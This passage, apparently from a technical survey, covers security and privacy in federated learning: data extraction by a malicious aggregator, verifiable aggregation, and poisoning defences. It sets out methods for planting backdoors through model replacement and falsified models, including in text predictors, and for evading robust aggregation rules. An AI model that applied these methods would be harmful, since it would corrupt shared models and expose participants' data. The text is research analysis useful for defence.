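They mainly tested a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 images and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews. They also used MNIST digits, ImageNet photographs, spam emails and text messages. From batches of 20, they could extract about 95% of the MNIST images and 59% of the ImageNet images individually, though with noise.

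Another test varied the number of real participants in a round of 50, each with 20 images.

| Real participants, including the target | Target's images extracted individually |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 13.3% |
| 40 or more | 0% |

The paper's text gives 95% for the first row, which does not match its table. With either figure, the attack works best when the aggregator controls nearly all the participants in the round, but it still recovers some images when only 20 of the 50 are fake.

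These percentages count images that the aggregator could separate from the others, but on average the noise in them was much stronger than the signal. The aggregator can reduce the noise because trap weights often make the same image recoverable from many neurons, in some cases about 70 out of 1,000. Each copy has different noise, so averaging 49 equally noisy copies would reduce the noise by a factor of seven. The aggregator does not know which copies show the same image, so it discards the noisiest, groups the rest by similarity and averages each group.

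Clipping has another weakness, because it limits the length of a whole layer's gradient, not each neuron's part. If the limit is 1 and 1,000 neurons contribute equally, each neuron's gradient can be at most about 0.03 long. If 100 neurons produce nearly all of the gradient, each can reach 0.1, while the noise stays the same. Boenisch and colleagues concentrated the gradient in this way by adding an output class that matches no real data and connecting it strongly to only a tenth of the neurons. The images recovered from those neurons were much clearer.

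On the film reviews, replacing each noisy embedding with the nearest word often removed the noise completely. The exception was when the model already classified a review correctly, because the gradient was then tiny. Recovery from text messages fell faster than recovery from emails as the noise increased.

The intended protection was weak in most of the image tests. Even with every share included, the noise had a standard deviation of only a tenth of the clipping limit. Stronger noise would blur the images more and reduce the model's accuracy, but a lone target would still get far less protection than the stated privacy budget implies.

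### The imbalance of power

Boenisch and colleagues blame the privacy failure on an imbalance of power. The aggregator controls enrolment, selection and the weights, while the participants cannot verify one another. They don't claim to have broken secure aggregation or differential privacy.

Key registries and encrypted sums would probably fail against an untrusted aggregator, because Sybils (fake participants) can register and decrypt like any other participant. Letting participants decide when to join would reduce the aggregator's power but make the system much harder to run.

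They suggested that the parties could instead generate the noise jointly, using a cryptographic protocol that adds the full amount without revealing the noise to anyone. In the example, the target would then have noise of 10 even among 99 fake parties. They knew of no such protocol for federated learning and expected one to be too slow.

Fu and Wang have since built a faster one, after finding a serious flaw in several earlier designs. Those designs store numbers as multiples of a small fixed step. They draw standard noise in whole steps and then multiply it. If they multiply it by 10, for example, the noise is always a multiple of ten steps. If the true value is either 42 or 43 steps and the noisy result is 72, the true value must be 42. Using this flaw, Fu and Wang identified the right dataset nearly 100% of the time in attacks on DP-BREM+, a federated learning system.

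Their replacement builds each noise value from secret coin flips, so the value can land on any step. The method stays private even if all but one of the parties collude, provided they follow the protocol. In the test with handwritten digits, it matched the accuracy of central noise at every privacy budget. It was also up to 550 times faster than the flawed method for normally distributed noise. But an update with a million numbers needs a million noise values every round, and several parties must stay connected to generate them, so the method suits a group of servers better than phones.

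Adding the full noise in every round may still not be enough. In some training methods, each round's noise partly cancels noise from earlier rounds, which improves accuracy. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) warn in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* that a malicious aggregator with enough Sybils could repeat a round with different participants, work out the earlier noise and recover past updates. Participants would not notice the repetition, because each group sees the round only once. They propose having randomly chosen participants audit the aggregator's records each round.

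### When the aggregator writes the noise program

Local differential privacy still relies on a program on the participant's device to add the noise, and the aggregator's operator often writes that program. The program could send out raw data, skip the noise, or add too little. The participant would see only ordinary-looking numbers leaving the device.

*DataGuard* addresses the case of an untrusted aggregator. It points out that secure hardware on the aggregator's side doesn't solve the problem, because the operator can change the participants' program so that it no longer checks that hardware.

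The program is hard to check. Tools that test code for differential privacy are usually designed for honest programmers. An independent authority could inspect and sign the code, but would have to do so again for every update and every type of device. Even a program written in good faith can fail in ways that are hard to spot. For instance, a change in how the software rounds numbers during clipping can break the privacy guarantee without noticeably affecting accuracy.

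Another option is to run the untrusted code inside a trusted framework that wipes the chip's memory after each use. *DataGuard* estimates that wiping takes 0.3 seconds on a Google TPUv3 training chip, while the training step takes about 0.03 seconds.

### Enforcing the noise in the chip

*DataGuard* lets the untrusted program run any computation but controls what can leave the device. The chip attaches a tag to each block of data and treats every result as sensitive by default. Only a special instruction that adds noise can change the tag, and trusted software on the device stops data without the right tag from leaving.

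While adding noise, the chip sums the squares of the original numbers. For an update of (3, 4), the sum is 25, so the length is 5. At the end of the round, the program must call a second instruction, which compares this length with the clipping limit. If the update is too long, the trusted software stops the program without releasing the update. A counter tracks the number of rounds, so if each round uses 0.5 of a total budget of 10, the program can release at most 20 updates.

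A malicious program could put a patient's record, instead of a gradient, through the noise instruction. The record would be subject to the same length limit and noise, so the privacy guarantee would still hold. The chip also blocks the release of results if sensitive data affected what the program did next, because the program could leak information that way.

The basic design clips the gradient of a whole batch. An extended version clips each record's gradient separately and enforces random sampling of records, which allows more training rounds for the same privacy budget. The researchers simulated both versions on four chip designs, with eight image models and two language models.

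| Added cost | Basic version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Average slowdown | 0.09–0.20% | 0.31–0.55% |
| Chip area | About 0.01% | About 0.05% |
| Power | 0.07% | 0.1% |

The slowdown reached 2.08% for one small image model under the extended version. All of these figures compare *DataGuard* with chips that already clip gradients and add noise, so they measure only the overhead of enforcement. Local noise would still reduce accuracy, which was the larger problem in Lei and colleagues' leaf project. The results also come from simulations and circuit designs, not a manufactured chip.

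Participants would no longer have to trust the aggregator's program, but they would have to trust the chip, the device's main processor and its privileged software. That software sets the clipping limit and generates the noise, so the guarantee fails if it reuses old noise or draws it incorrectly. *DataGuard* does not protect anything computed outside the training chip, and it does not work on graphics processors, which many organisations use for training.

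The design assumes that participants control their own devices and can trust the system software. This is realistic for a hospital with its own servers but less convincing for Gboard on an Android phone, because Google develops both the operating system and the keyboard and also runs the aggregator.

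## How an aggregator can falsify the model and how its result can be checked

Differential privacy and secure aggregation limit what an aggregator can learn from the updates, but neither ensures that it returns the model those updates produce. An aggregator can falsify the model without looking at anyone's data. *VFL* (2020), a design for industrial devices, gives two motives: to save computation by skipping part of the aggregation, and to influence the model by forging the result. Al Zami, Uddin and Nguyen (2025), in *Secure UAV-assisted Federated Learning*, add that an aggregator may unfairly favour some participants' models over others.

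In the earlier three-participant example, the correct new weights were (0.49, 0.84). If the aggregator gave all three participants equal weight, the result would be (0.37, 0.97). A participant can test the new model only on its own records, and most kinds of falsification would pass that test.

| What the aggregator does | What a participant could notice from its own data |
|---|---|
| Drops chosen participants | Worse results, but only if its records resemble those of the dropped participants |
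| Changes how much each update counts | Usually nothing |
| Reuses updates from earlier rounds | Slower progress, which has many innocent causes |
| Skips the computation | An unchanged model is obvious, but an average of only some updates is not |
| Inserts a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates | Nothing, unless its records contain the trigger |
| Sends participants different final models | Nothing, unless they compare copies |
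| Halts training | No new model arrives, though the cause could be a crash |

### Dropping a few chosen participants

In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022), Severi, Jagielski and colleagues measured how much damage an attacker on the network can do by blocking updates from chosen participants. An aggregator can do the same by ignoring those participants' updates.

In one text classification test, blocking updates from only five participants cut the model's accuracy on one class from 87% to 17%. When the attacker added a poisoning attack of the same size, accuracy on that class fell to zero. The researchers suggest a government could use such an attack to censor a word prediction model, for example in a minority language.

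To choose its victims, the attacker keeps some examples of the target class and measures the model's error on them before and after each round. If the messages are encrypted, the attacker credits any improvement to everyone who took part, then averages each participant's score over many rounds. With 100 participants and ten per round, it needs about 46 rounds before it can expect to have seen every participant. An aggregator that receives separate updates can test each one directly, but with secure aggregation it would have to use the slower averaging method.

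Severi and colleagues also built a defence that selects the most helpful participants more often. It raised accuracy on the target class to 96% in the same test. But the server runs this defence, so it offers no protection when the server is the attacker.

### A backdoor for one participant

Participants can also insert backdoors through their updates, but averaging with other updates weakens these backdoors. An aggregator can add a backdoor after averaging, so it isn't diluted.

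In *Sniper Backdoor*, Abad, Paguada and colleagues (2022) had a malicious aggregator send a falsified model to one participant and the clean model to everyone else. They give the example of competing banks that train a credit-scoring model together, where the attacker wants to harm only one of them. The aggregator trains the model normally until it has almost stopped improving. It then makes the falsified version by training a copy for a little longer on images that carry a trigger and a false label. In one test, the trigger was four white pixels in the bottom right corner, and the copy learned to read a zero with those pixels as a nine.

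| Dataset | Participants | Highest success rate of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 5 | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5 | 94% |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 13 | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 10 | 84% |

On the first three datasets, the aggregator used a white-pixel trigger, and the backdoor barely changed the model's accuracy on clean images. The victim therefore could not have found the backdoor by testing the model on its own images. For CIFAR-100, the aggregator tailored the trigger to each image. The success rates are the highest across several settings.

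Abad and colleagues assume that participants submit their models anonymously, so much of the paper is about how the aggregator first works out which models come from the victim. The aggregator generates imitation data for each participant, simulates the whole federation, and trains another network to match models to their senders. Most aggregators already know where they are sending each model and need only some suitable images for the extra training.

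Participants could detect that the server sent one of them a different model by comparing hashes of the models they received. The hashes would still match if the server sent everyone the same backdoored model, so participants also need a way to check that the model was computed correctly from their updates.

### Tags that add up

Verifiable aggregation lets participants check that the returned result is the sum of their updates. Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025) combine it with secure aggregation in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*. A homomorphic authenticator is a short tag computed from data and a secret key. Adding several tags produces a valid tag for the sum of the data.

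1. Before training, a trusted party publishes the system's parameters and can then go offline. Each participant creates a secret key and a matching public key, and posts the public one on a bulletin board that everyone can read.
2. In each round, a participant trains the model and arranges its update into columns. It computes a tag for each column with its secret key, masks the update, and sends the masked update and the tags to the aggregator.
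3. The aggregator adds up the masked updates, which cancels the masks. It also adds up the tags for each column, then returns the summed update and the combined tags.
4. Each participant checks the combined tags against the summed update and the public keys of everyone who took part. If every tag is valid, it divides the sum by the number of participants and updates its own copy of the model. If any tag fails, it rejects the round.

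Participants have to compute the new model themselves. Pasquini and colleagues point out that checking the sum is meaningless if only the aggregator updates the parameters, because it could return a correct sum and then send out a different model.

Dividing by the number of participants also gives each one equal weight. To weight updates by the number of examples, as FedAvg does, each participant could multiply its update by its example count, then tag both the result and the count.

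### An altered sum fails the check

The real tags use elliptic curves, but ordinary arithmetic can show the idea. Suppose A, B and C hold the values 5, 8 and 2 and share a secret multiplier, 7. Each also has an offset that the other participants know but the aggregator does not. To make a tag, a participant multiplies its value by 7 and adds its offset.

| Participant | Value | Offset | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
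| A | 5 | 3 | 38 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 65 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Sum | 15 | 16 | 121 |

The aggregator returns the sum, 15, and the combined tag, 121. The participants calculate 7 × 15 + 16 = 121 and accept the result.

If the aggregator returns 20 instead, the tag should be 7 × 20 + 16 = 156, so 121 fails the check. The aggregator would have to add 35 to the tag, but it cannot calculate that amount without knowing the multiplier. If it secretly leaves out B, it gets a sum of 7 and a tag of 56, but the participants expect a tag of 7 × 7 + 16 = 65 and reject the result.

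This simple version breaks if one participant tells the aggregator the shared secrets. Several published schemes have the same weakness, including *VFL*, whose check relies on numbers the aggregator must not learn. In Bottoni and colleagues' scheme, anyone can check a tag with the public keys, but making a tag requires the participant's own secret key.

### What the tags cost

Bottoni and colleagues measured the overhead of the tags on a machine with 32 virtual processors. Their figures exclude the overhead of secure aggregation.

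| Task | Scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participant creates its tags | 1 million parameters | 2.8 seconds |
| Aggregator combines the tags | 100 participants | 2 milliseconds |
| Aggregator combines the tags | 1,000 participants | 15 milliseconds |
| Participant checks the result | 1 million parameters | 10 milliseconds |
| Participant sends its tags | 500,000 to 10 million parameters, in ten columns | 0.28 KB per column |

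A tag stays the same size however long its column is, so even the largest model needs less than 3 KB of tags. Creating tags would take longer on a phone than on the test machine. The paper does not explain why checking is about 280 times faster than tagging, although both must cover every number in the update.

Participants also have to round their updates, because the cryptography works on whole numbers. With two decimal places, accuracy on the CIFAR image dataset fell from 79% to 10%, but with four, the tags had no measurable effect on accuracy.

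### A check the aggregator can know about

A scheme published in October 2026 keeps the check simple without relying on a shared secret. Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, have participants derive a list of random numbers, $V$, from a hash of whatever the aggregator returns. Each participant then calculates the inner product of $V$ and its own update, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If the returned sum is correct, its inner product with $V$ equals the total of the participants' inner products:

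$$V \cdot \sum_u g_u = \sum_u V \cdot g_u$$

The unweighted gradients from the first example are (4, −2), (1, 0) and (−1, 3), which sum to (4, 1). If $V$ is (3, 5), their inner products with $V$ are 2, 3 and 12, which add up to 17. The inner product of the sum with $V$ is also 17, since 3 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 17. An altered sum of (5, 1) would give 20 and fail the check.

An aggregator that knew $V$ in advance could return (9, −2), which also gives 17. But $V$ depends on the returned result, so switching to (9, −2) would also change $V$, and the aggregator can't exploit $V$ even if it learns it.

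In the full protocol, the aggregator returns a sum that is still masked, and the participants remove the masks themselves. This also hides the finished model from the aggregator, which could matter to companies that plan to sell the model. For the check, each participant uploads only one masked number and a signature, regardless of the model's size.

The scheme fails if a participant helps the aggregator. If the aggregator returned (5, 1), C could report an inner product of 15 instead of 12, and the totals would match again. Liao and colleagues assume this does not happen, citing earlier work that found verification infeasible when participants deliberately upload false information to help the server.

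### Proving more than a sum

Tags and inner products work well for checking addition. But many aggregators also filter out suspicious updates, and participants cannot check that step by adding numbers. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* has the aggregator prove that it filtered and added the updates correctly.

Each participant first publishes commitments to the numbers in its update. A commitment hides a number but prevents the participant from changing it later. For a number $m$ and a random number $o$, it is

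$$\mathrm{COM}(m, o) = m \cdot G + o \cdot H$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve. Commitments add up in the same way as tags, so anyone can calculate a commitment to the sum.

The filter compares the direction of each update with that of the average and excludes updates that differ too much. The aggregator uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The proof shows that the aggregator calculated the comparisons correctly, applied the published threshold, and averaged the remaining updates. Outsiders can verify this without learning which updates the aggregator excluded, or even how many. The filter has to be simple because methods that sort numbers or take medians require much more computation to prove.

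Participants sign their commitments together with the round number and post them on a bulletin board where nobody can change or delete entries. Verifiers reject a proof that leaves out any valid submission posted before the deadline. The aggregator therefore cannot drop a submitted update, replace it or reuse one from an earlier round, but it can still decide whom to invite.

Creating and verifying the proofs took minutes in tests of a prototype, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. For larger models, the paper estimates the times on a cloud server:

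| Parameters | Participants | Creating the proof | Verifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 seconds | 842 seconds |

If the aggregator might collude with participants, each participant must also prove that its update has the right scale. For a million parameters, generating the proof adds about 156 seconds per participant, and verifying the proofs of 1,000 participants takes another 28 minutes.

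At half an hour per round, creating the main proofs alone would take about two months for a training run as long as Google's Gboard run, which took 3,000 rounds. The designers intend the system for groups of organisations and argue that hospitals could accept delays of minutes to hours, because collecting and preparing scans takes much longer. A federation that only needs a sum can use tags, which take far less computation. *PRoVeFL* instead has two servers check each other's work against participants' commitments.

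### Correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs

All of these methods check what the aggregator did with the updates, but not whether the updates themselves were sound. If A sends a poisoned value of 500 instead of 5, it can still create a valid tag for 500, and the check passes. A filter may remove the poisoned update, but the proof shows only that the aggregator applied the filter, not that the filter catches poisoned updates.

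An aggregator that controls registration can choose the result by enrolling a fake participant. For example, to change the sum from 15 to 20, it can enrol a participant, D, with a value of 5 and an offset of 6, which gives a tag of 41. The combined tag is now 162, and the participants calculate 7 × 20 + 22 = 162. The forged result passes because it is the correct sum of the updates from all four registered participants, including D.

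The aggregator can also leave out B's update by falsely announcing that B has disconnected. The others then omit B's offset and expect a tag of 7 × 7 + 7 = 56, which is what A's and C's tags add up to, so the check passes. The masks that Bottoni and colleagues describe do not allow for dropouts, so a missing update would make the sum unreadable. They say that their scheme can be extended to handle dropouts, but the check would then have to accept a shorter list of participants, and a false claim that B had disconnected could pass.

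The aggregator can also falsify the model before participants train it. In FedAvg, participants who receive a backdoored model train it further and return weights that may still contain the backdoor. Checking the tags and the sum doesn't reveal this, because the tags are valid and the sum is correct. To prevent it, participants would have to confirm that each round starts from the last verified result, which a phone that joins only once cannot do.

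Correct arithmetic doesn't keep data private either. If the aggregator sends out Fowl's sorting layer, participants will tag the updates that reveal their data, and the check will pass. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, the aggregator sees every update unencrypted, and the proofs hide the updates only from other parties.

Verification can conflict with privacy, because checking tags does not distinguish tampering from the noise an aggregator adds for central differential privacy. Participants would have to add the noise themselves before tagging their updates, or the aggregator would have to prove separately that it drew the noise correctly.

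A failed check does not show who caused the failure. When updates are masked, the aggregator cannot tell whether a participant's tag matches its update, so one malicious participant could send a bad tag and make an honest aggregator appear to have cheated. If the aggregator did cheat, participants can reject the false model, but they still need someone to run the next round.

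## Malicious participants and the defences that rely on an honest aggregator

Participants can verify that the aggregator added up their updates correctly, but the sum is still harmful if one of the updates is. Sending a harmful update is called poisoning. In data poisoning, a malicious participant runs the normal training program on corrupted examples, such as images with swapped labels. In model poisoning, it changes the numbers in the update directly. Some attackers want to ruin the model for everyone, while others plant a backdoor.

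The usual defences run on the aggregator, which has to examine the updates and treat them fairly.

### One update can replace the shared model

Averaging weakens a single malicious update, but the attacker can compensate by sending a larger one. Suppose ten participants train a model with one weight, currently 0.5, and the aggregator averages the weights they return. One participant is an attacker who wants the new weight to be 0.7. If the other nine return about 0.5, sending 0.7 moves the average only to 0.52, but sending 2.5 moves it to 0.7.

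Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this model replacement. Let $G$ be the current model and $X$ the one the attacker wants. If the aggregator applies a fraction $1/\gamma$ of each participant's change, the attacker sends

$$\tilde L = G + \gamma\,(X - G)$$

In the example, $\gamma$ is 10. The formula assumes that the other participants' changes roughly cancel out, as they tend to late in training.

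The researchers tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. They taught the model to label certain cars, such as green ones or those in front of a striped wall, as birds. Photos of such cars trigger the backdoor without any editing. A single malicious participant in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on other images. Data poisoning alone failed under the same conditions.

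They also trained a word predictor on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users and made it finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name. With model replacement, eight malicious participants were enough for an average success rate of 50%. A data-poisoning attacker would need 400 according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, according to its results.

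Both tests used a $\gamma$ of 100, and an aggregator that looks at individual updates could easily notice an update that large. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore added a term to the attacker's training objective that penalises looking unusual. If a detector checks only size, the attacker can scale the update up to the largest size allowed.

### Rules that resist outliers

Suppose four honest participants send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a malicious one sends 50. The mean is 10.8. The attacker could produce any other mean $v$ by sending $5v - 4$, since the honest values add up to 4. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates tolerates even one Byzantine participant (one that may send anything).

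Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. The median of the five values is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the attacker sent a value of five million. For a real model, the aggregator takes the median separately for each weight.

A trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. The aggregator sorts the participants' values, drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and averages the rest. With $k = 1$, it drops 50 and 0.9 and gets 1.03. To be safe, $k$ must be at least the number of malicious participants. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) derived limits on the error of both rules. For a fixed share of malicious participants, part of the error shrinks only when each participant has more data, so recruiting more participants does not remove it.

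Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. If there are $n$ updates and the aggregator assumes that at most $f$ are malicious, it gives each update $g_i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to $g_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the new shared update, and the aggregator discards all the others. In the example, with $f = 1$, each update has two neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01, while 50 scores about 4,792, so Krum picks 1.0.

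Krum throws away a lot of honest work, so practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. It had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one. They also restate a limit that applies to every robust rule. In the worst case, the squared distance between the rule's result and the true average of the honest updates is at least

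$$\frac{f}{n - 2f} \times \text{the spread of the honest updates}$$

The spread is the honest updates' average squared distance from their own mean. With 100 participants, the fraction is 0.125 if 10 are malicious and 2 if 40 are. No rule works once half are malicious. The limit also grows with the spread, so an attacker can distort the result more when the hospitals in a federation have very different patients than when their patients are alike.

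### Hiding among honest updates

An attacker can shift the median of the gradients without sending values that stand out. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives the example of three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones, −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Less extreme malicious values would also work, since any two numbers below −0.1 give the same median.

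In the same paper's attack on Krum, the malicious participants all send the same update, which is the honest average multiplied by a small negative number. These copies are at distance zero from one another, which lowers their scores, so Krum can pick one of them. The attacker has to know or estimate the honest average.

When Krum picks a malicious update, no other updates dilute it. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports a test with ten participants in which Krum chose the single attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attacker had scaled its update by a factor of only two. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that Krum made their backdoor attack more effective.

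### Comparing updates with the aggregator's own

These rules all depend on the honest participants being in the majority. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, drop that requirement by giving the aggregator some data of its own. Its operator collects a small, clean "root dataset", typically of about 100 examples, and the aggregator trains on it in each round to get a reference update, $g_0$. It then gives each participant's update a trust score based on how closely its direction matches:

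$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle g_i, g_0 \rangle}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The aggregator rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, with the trust scores as weights:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j} \sum_i TS_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

Suppose the reference update is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Sender | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
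|---|---|---|---|
| Honest participant | (6, 8) | 1 | (3, 4) |
| Honest participant | (4, 3) | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| Attacker pushing backwards | (−30, −40) | 0 | Ignored |
| Attacker pushing sideways | (500, 0) | 0.6 | (5, 0) |

The result is (3.84, 2.69). Without the attackers it would be (3.49, 3.51), so the sideways update still has an effect, but a small one for its size.

On handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues' defence, FLTrust, kept the error rate at 4% even when 60% of the participants colluded in an attack designed against it. An attack designed against Krum, another defence, raised the error rate of a model trained with it from 10% to 90%.

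FLTrust is less reliable when the root data do not resemble the participants' data, because honest participants with unusual records then look suspicious. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, tested it on camera-trap photographs of wildlife from a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland. A poisoning attack cut FLTrust's accuracy from 64% to 43%. Their version, which gives each region its own server and root dataset, fell only from 65% to 60%. Plain FedAvg, with no defence, did best both with and without attacks. This is weak evidence for going without a defence, because limited computing power restricted training to 200 rounds. But it shows that a defence can do more harm than the attack.

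In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also consider it unrealistic to assume representative root data. Their aggregator instead generates artificial data from the sequence of shared models in the early rounds and measures each participant's error on it. One version flags every participant whose error is at or above the median, which excludes about half of them even when nobody is malicious. Another version groups participants by error and looks for outliers.

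### What each rule leaves to the aggregator

| Rule | What the aggregator must see | What it must hold | What it must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Every participant's value for each weight | Nothing extra | Whose updates to include |
| Trimmed mean | Every participant's value for each weight | Nothing extra | How many values to drop |
| Krum | Every whole update, to measure distances | Nothing extra | How many malicious participants to assume |
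| FLTrust | The direction and length of every update | A clean root dataset and a model trained on it | Which examples represent the task |

Cao and colleagues state that their attacker does not compromise the server. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* notes that the established robust aggregation rules all assume the aggregator applies them honestly.

A malicious aggregator can also do harm while following the aggregation rule. In the five-value example, an aggregator that enrols four Sybil participants, each sending 50, moves the median from 1.0 to 50. It could still produce a valid zero-knowledge proof that it computed the median correctly. With FLTrust, the operator could leave a minority language out of the root dataset, and the trust scores would then tend to reduce the influence of people who write in that language. Participants would have trouble telling this omission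 from an honest mistake.

### How much poisoning depends on the test conditions

Many poisoning experiments place malicious participants in every round, corrupt 20% to 50% of all participants, or let the attacker see honest updates. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that these conditions are rarely realistic. In their example, a federation picks ten of its 100 participants at random for each round. An attacker would have to corrupt 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of controlling at least four of the ten.

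The figure of 71 is for ten independent picks, in which the same participant could come up twice. If the ten must all be different, 69 are enough. The example applies only to attacks that need four participants at once. Model replacement needs one participant in one round. A single attacker among 100 has a 10% chance of selection in each round and is almost certain to be selected at least once in 100 rounds.

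Chen and colleagues compared ideal conditions with more realistic ones, in which participants had different mixes of data, devices differed in speed and some connections failed. They used FedAvg with no robust aggregation rule, and between 1% and 10% of participants were malicious. They measured a backdoor's success over the last tenth of training instead of only in the final round. They also measured the backdoor's stability and the model's accuracy on ordinary data.

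| Dataset | Contents | Backdoors under realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | Several attacks still worked well, though success could be unstable |
| FEMNIST | Handwritten characters | Success could be unstable |
| IMDB | Film reviews | Several attacks still worked well |
| AGNews | News articles | Several attacks still worked well |
| Texas100 | Hospital discharge records | One attack worked consistently, and three others were much weaker |
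| Purchase100 | Shopping histories | One attack briefly did well, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed |

Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. The researchers conclude that idealised tests often overstate the danger, and their results support this most strongly for tabular data. EdgeCase, the attack that kept working on the hospital records, targets rare inputs that honest participants seldom have, so their updates do little to correct it.

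The comparison changed data, devices and connections together, so it does not show which change weakened the attacks. The realistic setting excludes scaled updates, on the grounds that scaling visibly damages the model. Model replacement depends on scaling, so its poor results on tabular data are weak evidence about the full attack. Chen and colleagues also implemented attacks that try to ruin the whole model, but left out the results as incomplete.

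Random selection protects phones more than hospitals, because a small federation may include every hospital in every round. This protection also depends on an honest aggregator, because an intruder who controls the selection can recreate the conditions that Chen and colleagues call unrealistic.

They also surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning. Only three list a robust rule: IBM's platform, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower. Chen and colleagues attribute the low uptake of such defences to their complexity and their need for extra computation and infrastructure. Some frameworks try to keep attackers out instead. The one described in *Advances in APPFL* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) uses institutional logins to admit only known participants. This makes Sybils harder to create, but an intruder who breaks into a known hospital's systems can still poison the model under the hospital's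 name.

### Participants who reconstruct one another's data

A participant sees the shared model before and after each round, though not the others' updates. In the earlier three-participant example, any participant could work out the average gradient, (0.1, 1.6), from the learning rate and the change in the model's weights, then remove its own contribution. In a federation of two, this gives each participant the other's exact gradient if it knows how the aggregator weights the updates.

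With more participants, gradient inversion has to work on a mixture. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, had one participant make this easier by poisoning the model. Because gradient inversion works best on poorly trained models, an attacker who slows the training keeps the model in its leakiest phase. The attack repeats these steps:

1. The attacker compares two consecutive shared models and calculates the combined gradient.
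2. It searches for images that would have produced that gradient, using a pretrained network that generates images. Because it does not know which rule the aggregator uses, it tries imitations of several, including the mean, the median and Krum.
3. It sends back a harmful update, for example its gradient with every sign reversed.

The researchers tested this with ten participants and small images of digits and clothing. Reversing the signs cut the digit model's accuracy from 81% to 48% and let the attacker reconstruct images better than passive listening did. Even in the first round, before poisoning could help, the search recovered recognisable shapes. Its average error was 0.29 on digits, compared with 0.41 for Geiping's older gradient inversion method.

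When the attacker only listened or planted a backdoor, all four robust rules in the test, including the median and Krum, could make its reconstructions more accurate than they were with no defence. Yue and colleagues suggest this is because robust rules can slow training and because they let fewer participants contribute to the result. Krum is the extreme case because it applies a single participant's update, which everyone in the federation can then read from the change in the shared model.

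During the first 20 rounds, stronger local noise sometimes helped the attacker, apparently by slowing training. Later, the strongest noise hid the data better. The researchers report that a badly chosen defence improved the reconstructed images by 10% to 15%. Some defences did help. Against reversed signs, for example, the median made the clothing images harder to reconstruct.

Yue and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the attacker's error and use it to predict these effects. An upper limit can fall without the actual error falling, so the evidence for the effects comes from the experiments, which cover only ten participants and simple greyscale images. Some of the resemblance between the recovered and original images may come from the image generator rather than the participants' data, a problem that Guo and colleagues found in some earlier attacks. The attacker also does not learn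 whose image it has recovered.

Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker works from the shared model, which every participant needs in order to train.

### The conflict between hiding and filtering

Secure aggregation also interferes with robust rules. With masks on the updates, the aggregator in the five-value example learns only that the total is 54, and cannot tell whether one participant sent 50 or all five sent about 10.8. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this helps their attack, since nobody can notice the oversized update or trace it to its sender.

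Cryptography can compare numbers without revealing them, but this takes a lot of computation. An ordinary program can compare two numbers digit by digit and stop at the first difference. With hidden numbers, the stopping point would reveal information about them, so the program has to process every digit every time. Finding a median takes many such comparisons for each weight, and a model may have millions of weights. Partly for this reason, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* does not hide updates from the aggregator, while other designs split the filtering among several servers.

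Chen and colleagues' survey lists both secure aggregation and Krum as features of IBM's platform and Flower, but does not show whether a user can turn on both at once. Standard Krum needs the individual updates that secure aggregation hides, so an operator would normally have to choose between hiding participants' updates from the aggregator and using Krum to protect the model from malicious participants.

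### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

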